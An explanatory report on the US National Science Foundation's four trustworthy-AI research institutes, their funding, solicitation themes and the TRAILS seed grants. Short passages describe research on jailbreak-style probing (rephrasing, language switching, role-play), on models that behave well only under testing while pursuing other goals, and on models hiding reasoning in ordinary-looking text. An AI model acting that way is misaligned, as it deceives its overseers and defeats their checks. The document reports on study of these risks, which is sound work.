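# The trustworthy-AI institutes of the US National Science Foundation and what their research produced

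## What are the NSF's trustworthy-AI institutes?

The National AI Research Institutes are consortia of American universities that run large AI research programs funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the country's main civilian funder of basic AI research. Most of them develop AI for a particular field, such as farming, chemistry or schooling. Four have a mandate to study whether people can rely on AI, who is responsible for it, and how secure it is. AI2ES works on weather forecasting, TRAILS on AI in law and society, ACTION on computer security, and ARIA on AI assistants for mental health.

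*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US*, published in August 2019, recommended multi-university centers for long-term AI research. More than 100 researchers drew it up under the Computing Community Consortium. NSF launched the institutes program that October with the federal departments of agriculture, transportation and homeland security, and announced the first institutes in 2020.

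### How an institute works

An AI Institute must join several organizations under one lead institution, usually a university. NSF chose TRAILS and ACTION from proposals submitted in response to *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), a solicitation, or public call for proposals on themes set by NSF. Each team could request $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, or about $4 million a year. It needed a lead scientist, a separate managing director to run operations, and an outside advisory board. It also had to combine "foundational" research, on AI methods that belong to no particular field, with "use-inspired" research, on problems from a field such as weather or health.

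NSF funds each institute through a cooperative agreement, which US law reserves for projects in which the agency expects to be substantially involved during the work. With an ordinary research grant, the agency picks a proposal, pays, and reads the yearly reports, while the researchers run the project. An AI Institute's agreement has a long list of special conditions that divide duties between NSF and the university, and the institute must hold a strategic planning retreat within the first 90 days. NSF also reviews the institute every year, sometimes with a site visit, and each year's money depends on passing that review. A "$20 million institute" therefore has only the current year's budget in hand, and can expect more if NSF is satisfied and still has the funds.

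Other federal agencies and private companies pay part of the cost. Most agencies transfer money to NSF, which pools it and manages the award. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) makes and manages its awards itself, so some of the farming institutes run entirely on its money. Companies make yearly donations to NSF. In the 2021 solicitation, NSF barred a sponsoring company from joining proposals in the theme it sponsored and from watching the review. NSF could still show the company the leading proposals, with unsigned reviews, and hear its opinion before deciding. A sponsor gets a royalty-free license to the resulting inventions and may place its researchers at an institute that agrees. Contributions can be small, such as the $1 million over five years that the bank Capital One is giving ARIA, according to Brown University (2025), which leads that institute with a $20 million NSF grant.

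### The rounds of funding

NSF began with five institutes at $20 million each, and USDA added two more for $40 million (NSF, 2020). A year later, Bates (2021), in *Expanding the geography of innovation*, reported 11 new institutes at a combined $220 million. Only two of those 11 were funded by NSF alone, according to NSF's published list of sponsors. In May 2023, NSF announced a third round of seven institutes and $140 million.

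The next solicitation, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), covered two years of awards. It provided for up to two astronomy institutes, with the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, paying half. Granted AI's *Complete Guide to NSF AI Funding 2026* lists these at the University of Texas at Austin and Northwestern University, with $20 million each. In July 2025 NSF announced another $100 million for five institutes and a hub at the University of California, Davis, that connects the whole network. The five included three renewals of institutes from 2020, but not a renewal of AI2ES.

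| Announced | Institutes | Sum | Funding partners besides NSF | Trustworthy-AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | $140 million | USDA, Homeland Security, Transportation | AI2ES |
| 2021 | 11 | $220 million | USDA, Homeland Security, Amazon, Google, Intel, Accenture | none |
| 2023 | 7 | $140 million | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Homeland Security, USDA, Education, Defense, IBM | TRAILS, ACTION |
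| 2024 | 2 | $40 million | Simons Foundation | none |
| 2025 | 5, of which 3 renewals | $100 million, including the hub | Capital One, Intel | ARIA |

With each renewed institute counted once, that makes 29 institutes and about $640 million in announced funding. There seems to have been no call for new institutes since. In November 2026, NSF's program page still listed the themes of the 2023 solicitation. The program continues under a new label, and NSF still lists the institutes among the things it supports on *Super Intelligence*, a page it renamed to comply with a September 2026 executive order.

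The process is slow compared with the technology. Full proposals for TRAILS and ACTION were due on May 13, 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is relevant when looking for chatbot research in their early plans. ARIA's deadline was May 17, 2024, and its researchers held their opening meeting in November 2025.

NSF said the seven institutes in its 2023 round would promote "ethical and trustworthy AI systems and technologies", but it funded only one of them, TRAILS, under the theme "Trustworthy AI". The other six covered five themes: intelligent agents for cybersecurity, climate-smart agriculture and forestry, the neural and cognitive foundations of AI, AI for decision making, and AI for education, which received two institutes. If the $140 million was split evenly, TRAILS received about $20 million.

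### Five terms

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify relying on something, such as an elevator's sound cables and working brakes. A nervous person may avoid a safe elevator, or a calm one may ride in an unsafe one. Hal Daumé III, the computer scientist who directs TRAILS, has called these two mistakes "undertrust" and "overtrust". The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) states the aim that people's trust in AI systems should match how trustworthy the systems are.

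Writers differ on which properties make AI trustworthy. Gibson, in *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers*, treated trustworthiness in weather models as accuracy and reliability. TRAILS adds safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, explainability and accountability. Accuracy and reliability are most of what a hail forecast needs, but software that advises a judge on bail needs more, because a defendant may have good grounds to object to an accurate system that nobody can question.

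Robustness means that a system keeps behaving correctly or safely under unusual inputs or deliberate attack. A spam filter is robust if it still catches junk mail when senders misspell the telltale words.

Alignment means making a system's behavior match what people intend and value. Suppose a traveler asks an AI assistant for the cheapest flight and gets one that requires two nights in airports. The assistant did what the traveler said but not what the traveler meant, which is a small failure of alignment. Robustness would not have prevented it, since an assistant that is very hard to fool can still misjudge what the traveler wants.

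Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI. For example, a month-long national power cut in winter would kill many people.

### The four institutes

AI2ES is the NSF AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography. The University of Oklahoma has led it since 2020 under Amy McGovern, a professor of computer science and meteorology, with $20 million from NSF. Its members include AI developers, atmospheric and ocean scientists, and specialists in risk communication, who work directly with forecasters and others who use the predictions. McGovern told NSF in an interview that tornado warnings come about 15 minutes ahead on average, so forecasters have little time to decide whether to trust an AI system. By 2023, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration,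 the federal weather agency, was testing a severe-weather system based on the institute's work. With partners around Corpus Christi, Texas, the institute also improved a model that predicts, up to 120 hours ahead, when cold water will leave sea turtles too lethargic to swim. Rescuers saved over 700 turtles in the season before McGovern's interview. It is unclear how many of those rescues were due to the AI, because Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi had worked on such forecasts for years before AI2ES joined.

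TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, started in 2023 with $20 million. NSF funds it together with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, whose staff also collaborate on benchmarks and certification methods. The University of Maryland leads, George Washington University and Morgan State University are the main partners, and a psychologist at Cornell University contributes work on human judgment. The research has four strands:

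- participatory design, which brings the people whom a system affects into its making;
- methods and metrics, the technical machine-learning strand;
- sense-making, or how people interpret AI systems and come to trust them;
- participatory governance, on how policymakers can encourage accountability and wider participation.

TRAILS has the broadest mandate of the four institutes and is the only one in which law and public policy are a main part of the research.

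The University of California, Santa Barbara, leads the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION), which NSF, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM fund jointly. Like TRAILS, it dates from 2023, with an award of up to $20 million. Its researchers want to build AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps toward a goal, to defend computer networks. The agents would anticipate attacks, take corrective action, and cooperate with human security staff at every stage of the defense.

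ARIA, the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants, is the newest institute. It is unrelated to the British research agency with the same acronym. NSF announced its five-year, $20 million grant on July 29, 2025. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, directs it with her colleague Suresh Venkatasubramanian as co-director. The partners include Dartmouth College, Carnegie Mellon University, New York University, two University of California campuses, and Data and Society, an independent research institute. They aim to develop AI assistants that can interact with people in a trustworthy and sensitive way, and they chose mental and behavioral health as the test case because mistakes there do so much damage. Pavlick considers it part of the job to work out which systems nobody should build. Brown University (2025) reported that the team's opening meeting included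 discussion of a rating for mental-health AI in the style of *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests household products.

### Why these four

This report includes institutes whose mandates include research on trustworthy, accountable or secure AI. AI2ES and TRAILS clearly qualify because both have "trustworthy AI" in their names and study trust directly. ARIA qualifies through the 2023 solicitation, in which NSF made alignment one of three required goals under the theme "Strengthening AI". NSF did not sort ARIA and the other 2025 institutes by theme when it announced them, but ARIA's researchers have organized their work around the same three goals.

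ACTION is the least obvious member because its main work is using AI to secure computers, not securing AI itself. It belongs here because an agent with authority over a network's defenses becomes a target, and NSF asked for the agents to be protected as well as the networks.

This report does not count the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making, led by Carnegie Mellon University, as a trustworthy-AI institute. NSF funded it in 2023 under "AI for Decision Making" to help emergency managers and public health officials reach decisions that are "data driven, robust, agile, resource efficient and trustworthy". Trustworthiness is one of several qualities the decisions should have, and the research is about making good decisions in a disaster or an epidemic. Other institutes in the program use similar wording, such as one at Ohio State University that promised "robust, trustworthy and transparent"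 computing infrastructure for scientists. Including institutes just because they use the word would enlarge the group without adding much research on trust.

This line excludes some relevant work. The institute for the foundations of machine learning at the University of Texas at Austin, among those NSF renewed in 2025, has studied how to reduce racial bias in software that sharpens blurred photographs of faces. It also plans to work on the reliability of models in medicine.

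## What did NSF ask these institutes to study?

NSF funded AI2ES under its 2019 solicitation, TRAILS and ACTION under the 2021 one, and ARIA under the 2023 one. It published another solicitation between the first two but funded none of these four institutes under it. NSF first listed properties that a trustworthy system should have, then asked for a general account of trust, and finally made alignment compulsory. It asked for robustness every time, but never for research on catastrophic risk.

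### 2019: four properties

"Trustworthy" was already an established word at NSF. Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) traces the word to a series of NSF programs on trusted and trustworthy computing that began in 2001.

For its 2019 theme "Trustworthy AI", NSF picked out four properties. People should be able to trust a system to work reliably, to explain its conclusions in terms they understand, not to leak the personal data used to train it, and not to show socially harmful biases.

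The passage on reliability is the most technically demanding in the three solicitations. NSF wanted researchers to do much more than report a score on a set of test problems, as was usual. For the most critical uses, it suggested mathematical guarantees of how bad a system's answer can be in the worst case and how long the answer can take. Where some error is tolerable, a probabilistic guarantee might be enough, but researchers would have to state exactly what it covered, because a system that copes with random noise can still fail against an attacker. Suggested topics included detecting inputs designed to fool a system and verifying robustness by both proof and experiment.

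Wing explains why such proofs are hard to get for AI. To verify an ordinary program, a computer scientist shows that

M ⊨ P,

which means that the program M satisfies the property P. If P is "never gets stuck", the proof covers every possible run of the program, so nobody has to test the runs one by one. A machine-learned model is different because nobody expects it to work on all possible data. A model that recognizes cars in street photographs has no need to handle chest X-rays. Wing therefore proposes to prove

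D, M ⊨ P,

where D is an explicit description of the data on which the property should hold. The proof is then only as good as D, and D has to describe data that nobody has seen yet. The right property also depends on the job. Software that looks for cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but software that inspects new cars at the factory should not.

NSF also described research problems for the other three properties. It wanted explanations to convey how confident the system is, and suggested drawing on psychology and philosophy to learn what makes an explanation acceptable. On privacy, it named several existing techniques and wrote that the topic extended well beyond them. On bias, it asked which mathematical definitions of fairness are achievable in a given setting and which are provably impossible. An institute could work on one branch of AI or many, but it was supposed to study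 governance and ethics as well as technology.

### 2021: trustworthy, and also trusted

NSF opened the 2019 theme by arguing that more *trust* in AI would speed up its adoption. In the 2021 version, it changed *trust* to *trustworthiness*. Advertising can raise trust without improving a system, so it could count as a success under the 2019 wording but not the new one. NSF kept trust as a goal, asking for systems that deserve trust and that the people affected by them actually trust.

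In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI-ethics conferences. They point out that researchers often use "trustworthiness" both for what a system is like and for how people perceive it. They also found that the research often favored technical precision over social and ethical questions. Applicants for the 2021 theme could not do that, because NSF required every proposal to cover three dimensions and integrate them.

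The first dimension, "Foundations of Trust and Trustworthiness", is about what makes an AI system trustworthy. NSF reasoned that people trust cars and electric lights because these are predictable, meet measurable standards, and have known faults that somebody can fix. Trust in AI is harder to establish, it said, "especially as AI researchers pursue general (a.k.a. strong) AI", meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. The requirements for trusting such a system start to resemble those for trusting another person. People want to know that it will act in their best interests, stay within the law, and take their values into account.

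The remark describes something very close to alignment, although NSF did not use the word. But NSF included it to explain why trust is a difficult subject and set no task based on it, so a team could meet every requirement of the theme without studying general AI.

The engineering dimension, "Building Trustworthy Systems," contains the robustness requirements. NSF wanted systems to withstand unexpected events, questionable decisions, and data of unknown origin or designed to fool them. They should also keep working when information is ambiguous or comes from an untrustworthy source. NSF wanted systems to estimate their own reliability in each situation, detect when a task is beyond their capabilities, and alert users in good time. For example, a hail model might flag a storm unlike any in its training data. Systems should also be able to adapt, recover or be repaired when conditions change.

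This list is broader and less exact than the one from 2019. NSF still mentioned formal methods but no longer mentioned worst-case guarantees. It now counted how people build a system as part of the system's trustworthiness: who is on the development team, whether the people affected have a say, and how sound the testing and auditing are.

Under "Ethical and Societal Considerations", NSF asked for systems that fit into existing institutions and respect the values and autonomy of the people they affect. One system may affect groups with very different beliefs and traditions, so the work needed social scientists as well as engineers. NSF called this area "relatively underdeveloped". The TRAILS strands on participatory design and participatory governance closely match this part of the call.

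### What NIST was supposed to do

At the start of the 2021 theme, NSF acknowledged that the ability to measure trustworthiness was limited, and it wanted sound measurement in all three dimensions. NIST, which co-sponsored the theme, was a research partner in this measurement work.

NSF expected the institute to play a major role in developing measures of trustworthiness, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), testbeds (controlled settings for trying out systems), and certification methods (ways for an assessor to confirm that a system meets a standard). The institute and NIST might also write up best practices for building, buying, deploying and evaluating AI. NIST offered to help choose "grand challenge" problems and assemble data sets for them.

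The arrangement makes sense in principle because a standards agency can help spread a good measure that university researchers invent and nobody would otherwise use. But NSF left most of the details open. NIST employees could not appear in a proposal or receive money through it, but after NSF made the award, NIST could pay its own staff to join the research if the institute agreed. NSF did not commit NIST to adopting any measure the institute produced, and it asked the institute to develop certification methods, not to certify products.

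NIST had a smaller role in the next round. In 2023 NSF listed it as an agency that might contribute after seeing the proposals, and the alignment theme has no comparable passage on benchmarks or certification.

### 2021: agents that defend networks

ACTION's theme in the same solicitation was "Intelligent Agents for Next-Generation Cybersecurity". NSF wanted to prepare for a future in which both attackers and defenders use AI. Existing tools mostly looked for suspicious patterns in data, and NSF doubted they would cope with coordinated attacks by several skilled adversaries on many systems. It asked for agents that can reason about the actions, beliefs and goals of the people and machines on both sides of an attack.

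NSF wanted the agents to have an "appropriate" level of autonomy and to operate "in concert with human supervisory control". It also wanted them to reason about their own uncertainty and manage their mistakes, and asked for methods for dividing work between agents and human experts according to their strengths.

NSF's non-exhaustive list of seven suggested topics included protecting the agents themselves. NSF gave examples of attacks that defenses should cover, such as corrupting the data an agent learns from, giving it a false picture of what people are trying to do, or misleading it about how confident it should be and how much it should do on its own. An agent compromised in these ways could end up helping the attacker, which makes this topic the part of the theme closest to AI safety.

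However, NSF warned that proposals mainly about general work on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defenses against them, were unlikely to fit. It wanted new AI for reasoning and acting, with problems drawn from security. The general robustness of AI models was therefore not ACTION's main assignment, and for TRAILS it was one requirement among many. No institute in the 2023 round had it as its central task, though both calls mention attacks on AI.

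### 2023: grounding, instructibility and alignment

NSF published its next solicitation in August 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. The theme "Strengthening AI" appears to be a response to ChatGPT. NSF wrote that large models were already spreading into all kinds of products, even though they were unreliable and often could not justify their behavior in a way people understood.

NSF described a range from narrow to strong AI. Narrow systems can beat people at specific tasks but may be brittle in unexpected situations, easy to manipulate, and out of line with human values. Strong AI would learn and think as well as a person, and NSF wrote that nobody had demonstrated it yet. The "Strengthening AI" theme was to combine the high performance of narrow AI with the adaptability of strong AI. It therefore aimed to make AI more capable as well as safer, and an institute that fully succeeded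 would also have brought strong AI closer.

Every proposal had to advance all three of these goals:

- **Grounding.** A system must understand the concepts it works with and be able to show how its outputs connect to them. NSF expected this to help systems recognize their own risks and limitations.
- **Instructibility.** Experiments must show that a system changes its behavior appropriately after explicit feedback, even from people who are not experts. If a clinic's receptionist tells a scheduling assistant to keep Friday afternoons free, it should do so from then on without upsetting the rest of the calendar. NSF also wanted systems to use the same abilities in reverse, to teach people or explain a recommendation.
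- **Alignment.** NSF wanted to judge systems by how well their operations match "expectations of objective truths in a domain" and correspond to "societal expectations and human intentions".

NSF covered robustness under grounding. It reasoned that a system with a firmer understanding should adapt quickly to new fields, cope with surprises and resist malicious manipulation. This is a hypothesis, though it may be right. In 2019 NSF had treated robustness as something to prove or test directly, but here it mostly hoped that robustness would follow from better grounding.

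The definition of alignment is unusually wide because it includes factual accuracy. A chatbot that gives the correct dose of a medicine is better aligned than one that gets it wrong, even if both are equally geared toward doing what the patient wants. An institute could therefore make progress on alignment just by reducing factual errors. The definition also includes both the user's intentions and society's expectations, which can conflict. For example, a user may want help hiding income from the tax office, while society expects the assistant to refuse. NSF did not rank the two or specify whose expectations count as society's.

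Alignment was the only goal for which NSF explicitly required proposals to include "rigorous plans to evaluate this capability". This requirement was useful because showing that an AI system is aligned is much harder than promising that it will be. However, NSF did not name a benchmark, a method or a passing grade, so applicants and reviewers had to decide for themselves what counted as rigorous. NSF also did not raise the harder problem that a system might behave well only while it is being tested.

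Teams also could not rely mainly on bigger models and more data unless they gave compelling grounds to expect a breakthrough. They could choose any field of application, though NSF preferred fields that matter to collective well-being. Its examples included non-clinical aspects of mental health, which are close to the test case that ARIA's researchers chose.

### How NSF chose the winners

In the first round, NSF accepted full proposals without a preliminary stage, less than four months after publishing the solicitation. Teams that were not ready could apply for planning grants of up to $500,000 instead. From 2021 on, the competition had more stages. NSF said this would improve the full proposals and save teams with little chance of success from having to write one.

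Each team first sent a preliminary proposal, with six pages on its research and people. NSF replied with "encourage" or "discourage". This was only advice, so a discouraged team could still submit a full proposal, but a team that had skipped this stage could not. The full proposal had a 25-page project description, and a panel of outside experts normally reviewed it. NSF then invited some teams to a reverse site visit, in which they met the reviewers by video instead of hosting them at a university.

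| Stage | 2021 solicitation | 2023 solicitation (alignment theme) |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | October 2021 | August 2023 |
| Preliminary proposal | January 2022 | January 2024 |
| Full proposal | May 2022 | May 2024 |
| Reverse site visits | November–December 2022 | November–December 2024 |
| Planned start | June 2023 | June 2025 |

NSF program officers made recommendations based on the reviews. The other federal sponsors could observe the process and consult on the final choice. To limit the number of proposals, NSF allowed a university to lead at most two and a senior researcher to join only one. In 2022, this meant a senior researcher could not join both a trustworthy AI proposal and a cybersecurity agents proposal.

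Reviewers applied the two criteria that NSF uses for all its grants, intellectual merit (could the work advance knowledge?) and broader impacts (could it benefit society?). For the institutes they had additional questions:

- Would the institute contribute to understanding "the mechanisms underlying thought and intelligent behavior" and building them into machines?
- Would work on a practical field advance both AI and that field?
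- Would the institute have a lasting effect beyond its research, by training people, combining disciplines, creating new centers of AI research, and attracting outside partners?

Reviewers asked these questions for every theme, so they judged a trustworthy-AI proposal by the same list as a proposal for a farming institute. They could consider safety as part of the theme's description and, more loosely, as a benefit to society. The criteria favored new AI methods and large, varied teams with good plans for education. They were less favorable to a team that only wanted to test or audit existing systems, however useful that work, because NSF warned that proposals without ambitious plans for foundational AI research were unlikely to qualify.

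### Catastrophic risk

In the introduction to all three solicitations, NSF wrote that the capabilities and complexity of AI make it critical to understand "transparency, security, and control". It also counted AI safety as a relevant research area each time, and called for work on the benefits, effects and risks of AI systems, without saying how large those risks might be. The themes, research scope and review criteria do not include the words "catastrophic" or "existential", or mention humans losing control of AI.

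When NSF mentions disasters, it usually presents AI as part of the remedy. In 2021 it gave new pandemic diseases and climate change as examples of problems that better decision-making software might help with. The cybersecurity theme comes closest to treating AI as a source of large-scale danger, because NSF assumed that attackers would use AI too. But the harms it listed there included stolen intellectual property, fraud, disinformation and organizations losing the ability to function. In that theme, human control means a security team supervising its own tools.

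An applicant could still have proposed research on catastrophic risk, citing the terms "safety" and "control." But the team would have had to make its own case for the subject, and reviewers had no specific reason to prefer it to a proposal on, say, fair lending. NSF has since moved closer to the subject through AI Forge, a separate program for university-led teams. In June 2026, NSF and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, named AI control as one of the program's three research areas.

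| Solicitation and theme | Year | Robustness | Alignment | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 20-503, Trustworthy AI | 2019 | Formal or probabilistic guarantees; detection of inputs designed to fool a system | Not named; systems should respect legal and social norms | Absent |
| NSF 22-502, Trustworthy AI | 2021 | Required against unexpected events and deceptive data; systems should know their limits | Not named; systems should act in people's best interests and consider their values | Absent; one remark on the pursuit of general AI |
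| NSF 22-502, cybersecurity agents | 2021 | Defense of the agents is a suggested topic; general adversarial machine learning is discouraged as a main focus | Not named; agents work under human supervision | Absent; covers coordinated cyberattacks |
| NSF 23-610, Strengthening AI | 2023 | Expected to follow from grounding | Compulsory goal, with a rigorous evaluation plan | Absent |

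## How was the money divided, and which results can be credited to it?

TRAILS is a good institute for tracing how the money was divided because it has announced each of its seed grants, which are small awards an institute makes from its own budget to start new research. Of its 25 seed grants, 17 are mainly about human trust or governance by the sorting rule below, four are about robustness, four are about participation and education, and none are about alignment or catastrophic risk. Some TRAILS professors study alignment and attacks on language models, but other funders pay for part of that work.

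### The award and its four strands

The TRAILS award runs from June 2023 to May 2028. NSF first obligated, or legally committed, $2.25 million, and by September 2025 it had raised the total to $17,190,049, according to *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal award record on the commercial website HigherGov. NSF had therefore committed 86% of the announced $20 million before the award was half over, though TRAILS may not have spent all of it.

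TRAILS budgets the money so that no university receives more than half of it. There seems to be no public breakdown by university or research strand, so the four strands show what research was planned but not how much was spent on each.

Katie Shilton, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Maryland, leads the participatory design strand, which was named "social values" in the award's abstract. Its aim was for AI systems to reflect the values of the communities they affect. This aim is close to the definition of alignment, but the method is to bring people into the design process rather than to train or test a model's behavior. Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist, leads the methods and metrics strand, which includes tools for making AI more robust.

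The other two leaders are at George Washington University. David Broniatowski, an engineering professor who studies decisions under risk, leads the sense-making strand, in which researchers develop psychological measures of how people understand AI. Susan Ariel Aaronson, an expert on international data governance, leads participatory governance. The plan for her strand included ethnographers who would observe TRAILS itself to document how technical choices affect governance. Virginia Byrne leads Morgan State University's work, which spans all four strands and focuses on education.

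The abstract also lists two fields of application: systems that spread information, such as social media, and "energy-intensive systems", such as autonomous systems. The seed grants include projects in both fields.

### How the 25 seed grants divide

Any faculty member at the four universities can apply for a seed grant. TRAILS expects the winners to use their early results to compete for larger grants elsewhere. The four rounds of grants total about $3.45 million, roughly a sixth of the whole award. The average grant fell from about $190,000 in the first round to about $103,000 in the fourth.

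In the table, each project counts once, under the main thing its team planned to find out or build. The basis is the description TRAILS gave when it announced the grant, not any later paper. The categories work as follows:

- Participation and education covers teaching people about AI, or with it, and giving them a say in its design.
- Human trust covers how people perceive, understand and rely on AI.
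- Governance covers law, public policy, audits and the rules of institutions and platforms.
- Robustness covers whether a system works dependably in difficult conditions, including tests that expose its weaknesses. This is a little wider than the usual definition, so the count is more likely too high than too low.
- Alignment covers attempts to align a model or to test how well aligned it is.
- Catastrophic risk counts only where AI is a possible cause of the harm.

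| Round | Grants | Total | Participation and education | Human trust | Governance | Robustness | Alignment | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | $1.5 million | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| July 2025 | 7 | $750,000 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 5 | $515,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 25 | $3.45 million | 4 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

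**Human trust.** Five of the nine projects came from the first round, which UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024) describes. Marine Carpuat and Ge Gao wanted to learn how people judge whether a machine translation is correct, and to help them do it better. Adam Aviv and Michelle Mazurek asked whether users understand warnings that a system may be biased. Another team planned to test chatbots as a basis for a program to help smokers quit, and to ask smokers whether they trusted the chatbots. The other two projects involved robots, one to help parents care for autistic children and one to convey nods and other silent cues between blind and sighted people.

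In the second round, Broniatowski and the Cornell psychologist Valerie Reyna set out to compare how much people trust health information from AI and from humans, especially when the AI is wrong. A 2025 project studies how people's trust in AI changes when they take part in public red-teaming competitions, which involve deliberately looking for a system's flaws.

The two newest projects are on the language people use to express trust in AI and on restoring trust after an AI system fails. In the second, Broniatowski and Reyna will test whether explanations that fit people's values restore trust better than technical detail alone. People will need to use the results carefully, because a persuasive explanation could restore trust in a system that nobody has repaired.

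**Governance.** Two of the eight projects dealt with copyright. Soheil Feizi, a Maryland computer scientist, and the law professor Robert Brauneis asked whether an artist's style, as an image generator represents it, is distinct enough for the law to protect. Brauneis later joined Reyna's team to test how potential jurors judge whether two works are "substantially similar". Another first-round team planned a website to summarize TRAILS research for policymakers. A fourth project was about "effort-aware fairness", a legally grounded way to measure discrimination that would help auditors find and correct unfair decisions.

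Three further projects study social media platforms, audits and the division of responsibility for risk. Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* describes a simulation of how different kinds of platforms spread vital information during a disaster while holding back harmful content. In 2025 Aviv and Mazurek received money for an open-source auditing tool that would let outsiders test language models for their own purposes. Zoe Szajnfarber, a systems engineer, is comparing AI with older fields whose well-developed safety rules assign different risks to different organizations. AI rules often focus on the model or its data instead. The eighth project, from 2026, follows local officials in Maryland and Washington, D.C., as they apply broad AI principles in their daily work.

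**Participation and education.** One team adapted AI tools for teachers of music, art and physical education, and another wrote a guide for students and professors who build their own chatbots. TRAILS (2025) added a study of what young people and their families need in order to learn about AI. The 2026 round includes a four-course certificate for public health workers.

**Robustness.** Peng Wei and Furong Huang planned to work with a Federal Highway Administration laboratory to train driving software by trial and error, so that it could handle many kinds of traffic and driver behavior. In its newest round, in 2026, TRAILS funded five projects, only one of which is mainly about technical reliability. In that project, Wei and Nan Wu aim to make small vision-language models, which process both images and text, more reliable on autonomous drones. They aim to shorten delays in the drone's decisions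 and will use simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles.

The two 2025 projects in this group are less clear-cut. Jordan Boyd-Graber and Mohit Iyyer are collecting hard questions about images and text, because many existing test sets are artificial or easy to game. Skilled people will answer the questions too, which should show where models are weak. The other project uses data from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires to study how much people can rely on public safety information that language models extract during a disaster.

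Some of these classifications are debatable. Counting the auditing tool and the red-teaming competitions as robustness would raise that total to six. Effort-aware fairness could count as alignment if the term covers every attempt to make software respect a human value. Catastrophic risk would stay at zero under any reasonable sorting. The closest projects are the two on disasters, in which AI carries information about a fire or a pandemic but does not cause it.

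The counts are also limited as evidence, because the seed grants indicate what TRAILS wanted to start but not everything it paid for. TRAILS can choose only among the proposals it receives, and a professor with other money for robustness has less need of a seed grant. Goldstein, for example, leads the technical strand but is on none of the 25 teams. About five-sixths of the award went to things other than seed grants, possibly including his students' salaries.

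### The Broader Impact Awards

On March 11, 2026, TRAILS announced another 11 awards of up to $25,000 each, for a total of at most $275,000. The University of Maryland's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards to Cultivate Next Generation* lists them all. Under the same sorting rule, ten are about participation and education.

Most of the ten awards are for schools and colleges. These include seminars for community college leaders, lesson planning with social studies teachers, a workshop for trainee teachers and their mentors, a reading tutor for young children, and summer camps in Baltimore and Washington. Others are for training librarians to use AI search tools and showing parents how AI can help them seek special education services for their children. Boyd-Graber is creating a game show in which teams learn when to trust AI, and Shilton is helping to develop measures of success for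 participatory projects. The one governance award is for a toolkit that small organizations can use to assess their AI risks.

These 11 awards make the institute's portfolio look more educational, but together they cost less than two average grants from the first seed round.

### Who deserves credit for a paper?

Academic papers often have several funders. One grant may pay a doctoral student for a semester, another may pay a second student, and a company may donate computing time. The authors thank them all but rarely explain who paid for what. If a paper acknowledges award 2229885, TRAILS contributed something to it, but readers cannot tell how much, or whether the team would have written the same paper without that support.

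Many professors had research programs before TRAILS existed. Byrne, who served on the committee that reviewed the first seed grants, said some of the projects were "taking a fresh look at ideas" that members may already have been working on individually. In such cases, the institute may have sped up the work, changed its direction or replaced another source of money.

Membership in TRAILS is much weaker evidence of NSF funding than an acknowledgment is. *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*, on the TRAILS website, describes a one-year alignment project in which Furong Huang tests whether language models follow safety rules or only appear to. Her team rephrases requests, switches languages and sets up role-play to see whether a model that first refuses will then comply. It is also looking for models that behave well during tests while pursuing different goals.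 Huang is a TRAILS member, but the $1 million for the project came from Open Philanthropy, a private funder.

The same is true of two other projects. DARPA is paying $1.8 million for Feizi, Huang and a colleague at New York University to work on language models that stay accurate and resist manipulation, TRAILS reported. Open Philanthropy recommended $218,000 for Goldstein and Ashwinee Panda to study "encoded reasoning", according to Good Ventures' *University of Maryland — Study on Encoded Reasoning in LLMs*. The worry is that a model could hide steps of its thinking in text that looks ordinary to readers.

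The three grants total about $3 million, nearly as much as all 25 seed grants, although part of the DARPA money is for New York University. Counting everything that TRAILS professors publish would therefore credit the institute with a good deal of robustness and alignment work that others funded, while counting only papers with no other funder would leave out work that TRAILS supported. The acknowledgment test is a compromise between the two.

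Seed grants are better evidence of the institute's priorities because TRAILS reviewers selected each project for a known purpose. They are also useful for tracing some results. In TRAILS's *Partnerships*, the institute credits its researchers with three technologies now in use outside universities:

- a method for detecting language models' false statements, which led to a start-up called REL.AI;
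- Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, which is now part of Wikipedia's tools;
- BeFreeBot, a chatbot for people who want to quit smoking, with a link to the government's SmokeFree.gov.

BeFreeBot closely matches the first-round grant on chatbots for smokers, so there is a fairly good case for crediting it to TRAILS. The other two match none of the seed grants, though TRAILS may well have supported them in another way. Evidence of that has to come from the papers.

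It can be unclear how much credit even a seed grant deserves for later funding. Broniatowski has cited a seed project on teaching tools that led to a series of further grants, ending with $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton family foundations. TRAILS dates the project to its first round, but the description fits the second-round grant for music, art and physical education. That team started with existing AI tools for reading and math, and the $4.5 million is for math instruction. The seed grant may have helped the researchers win that money, but their work also built on the earlier tools.

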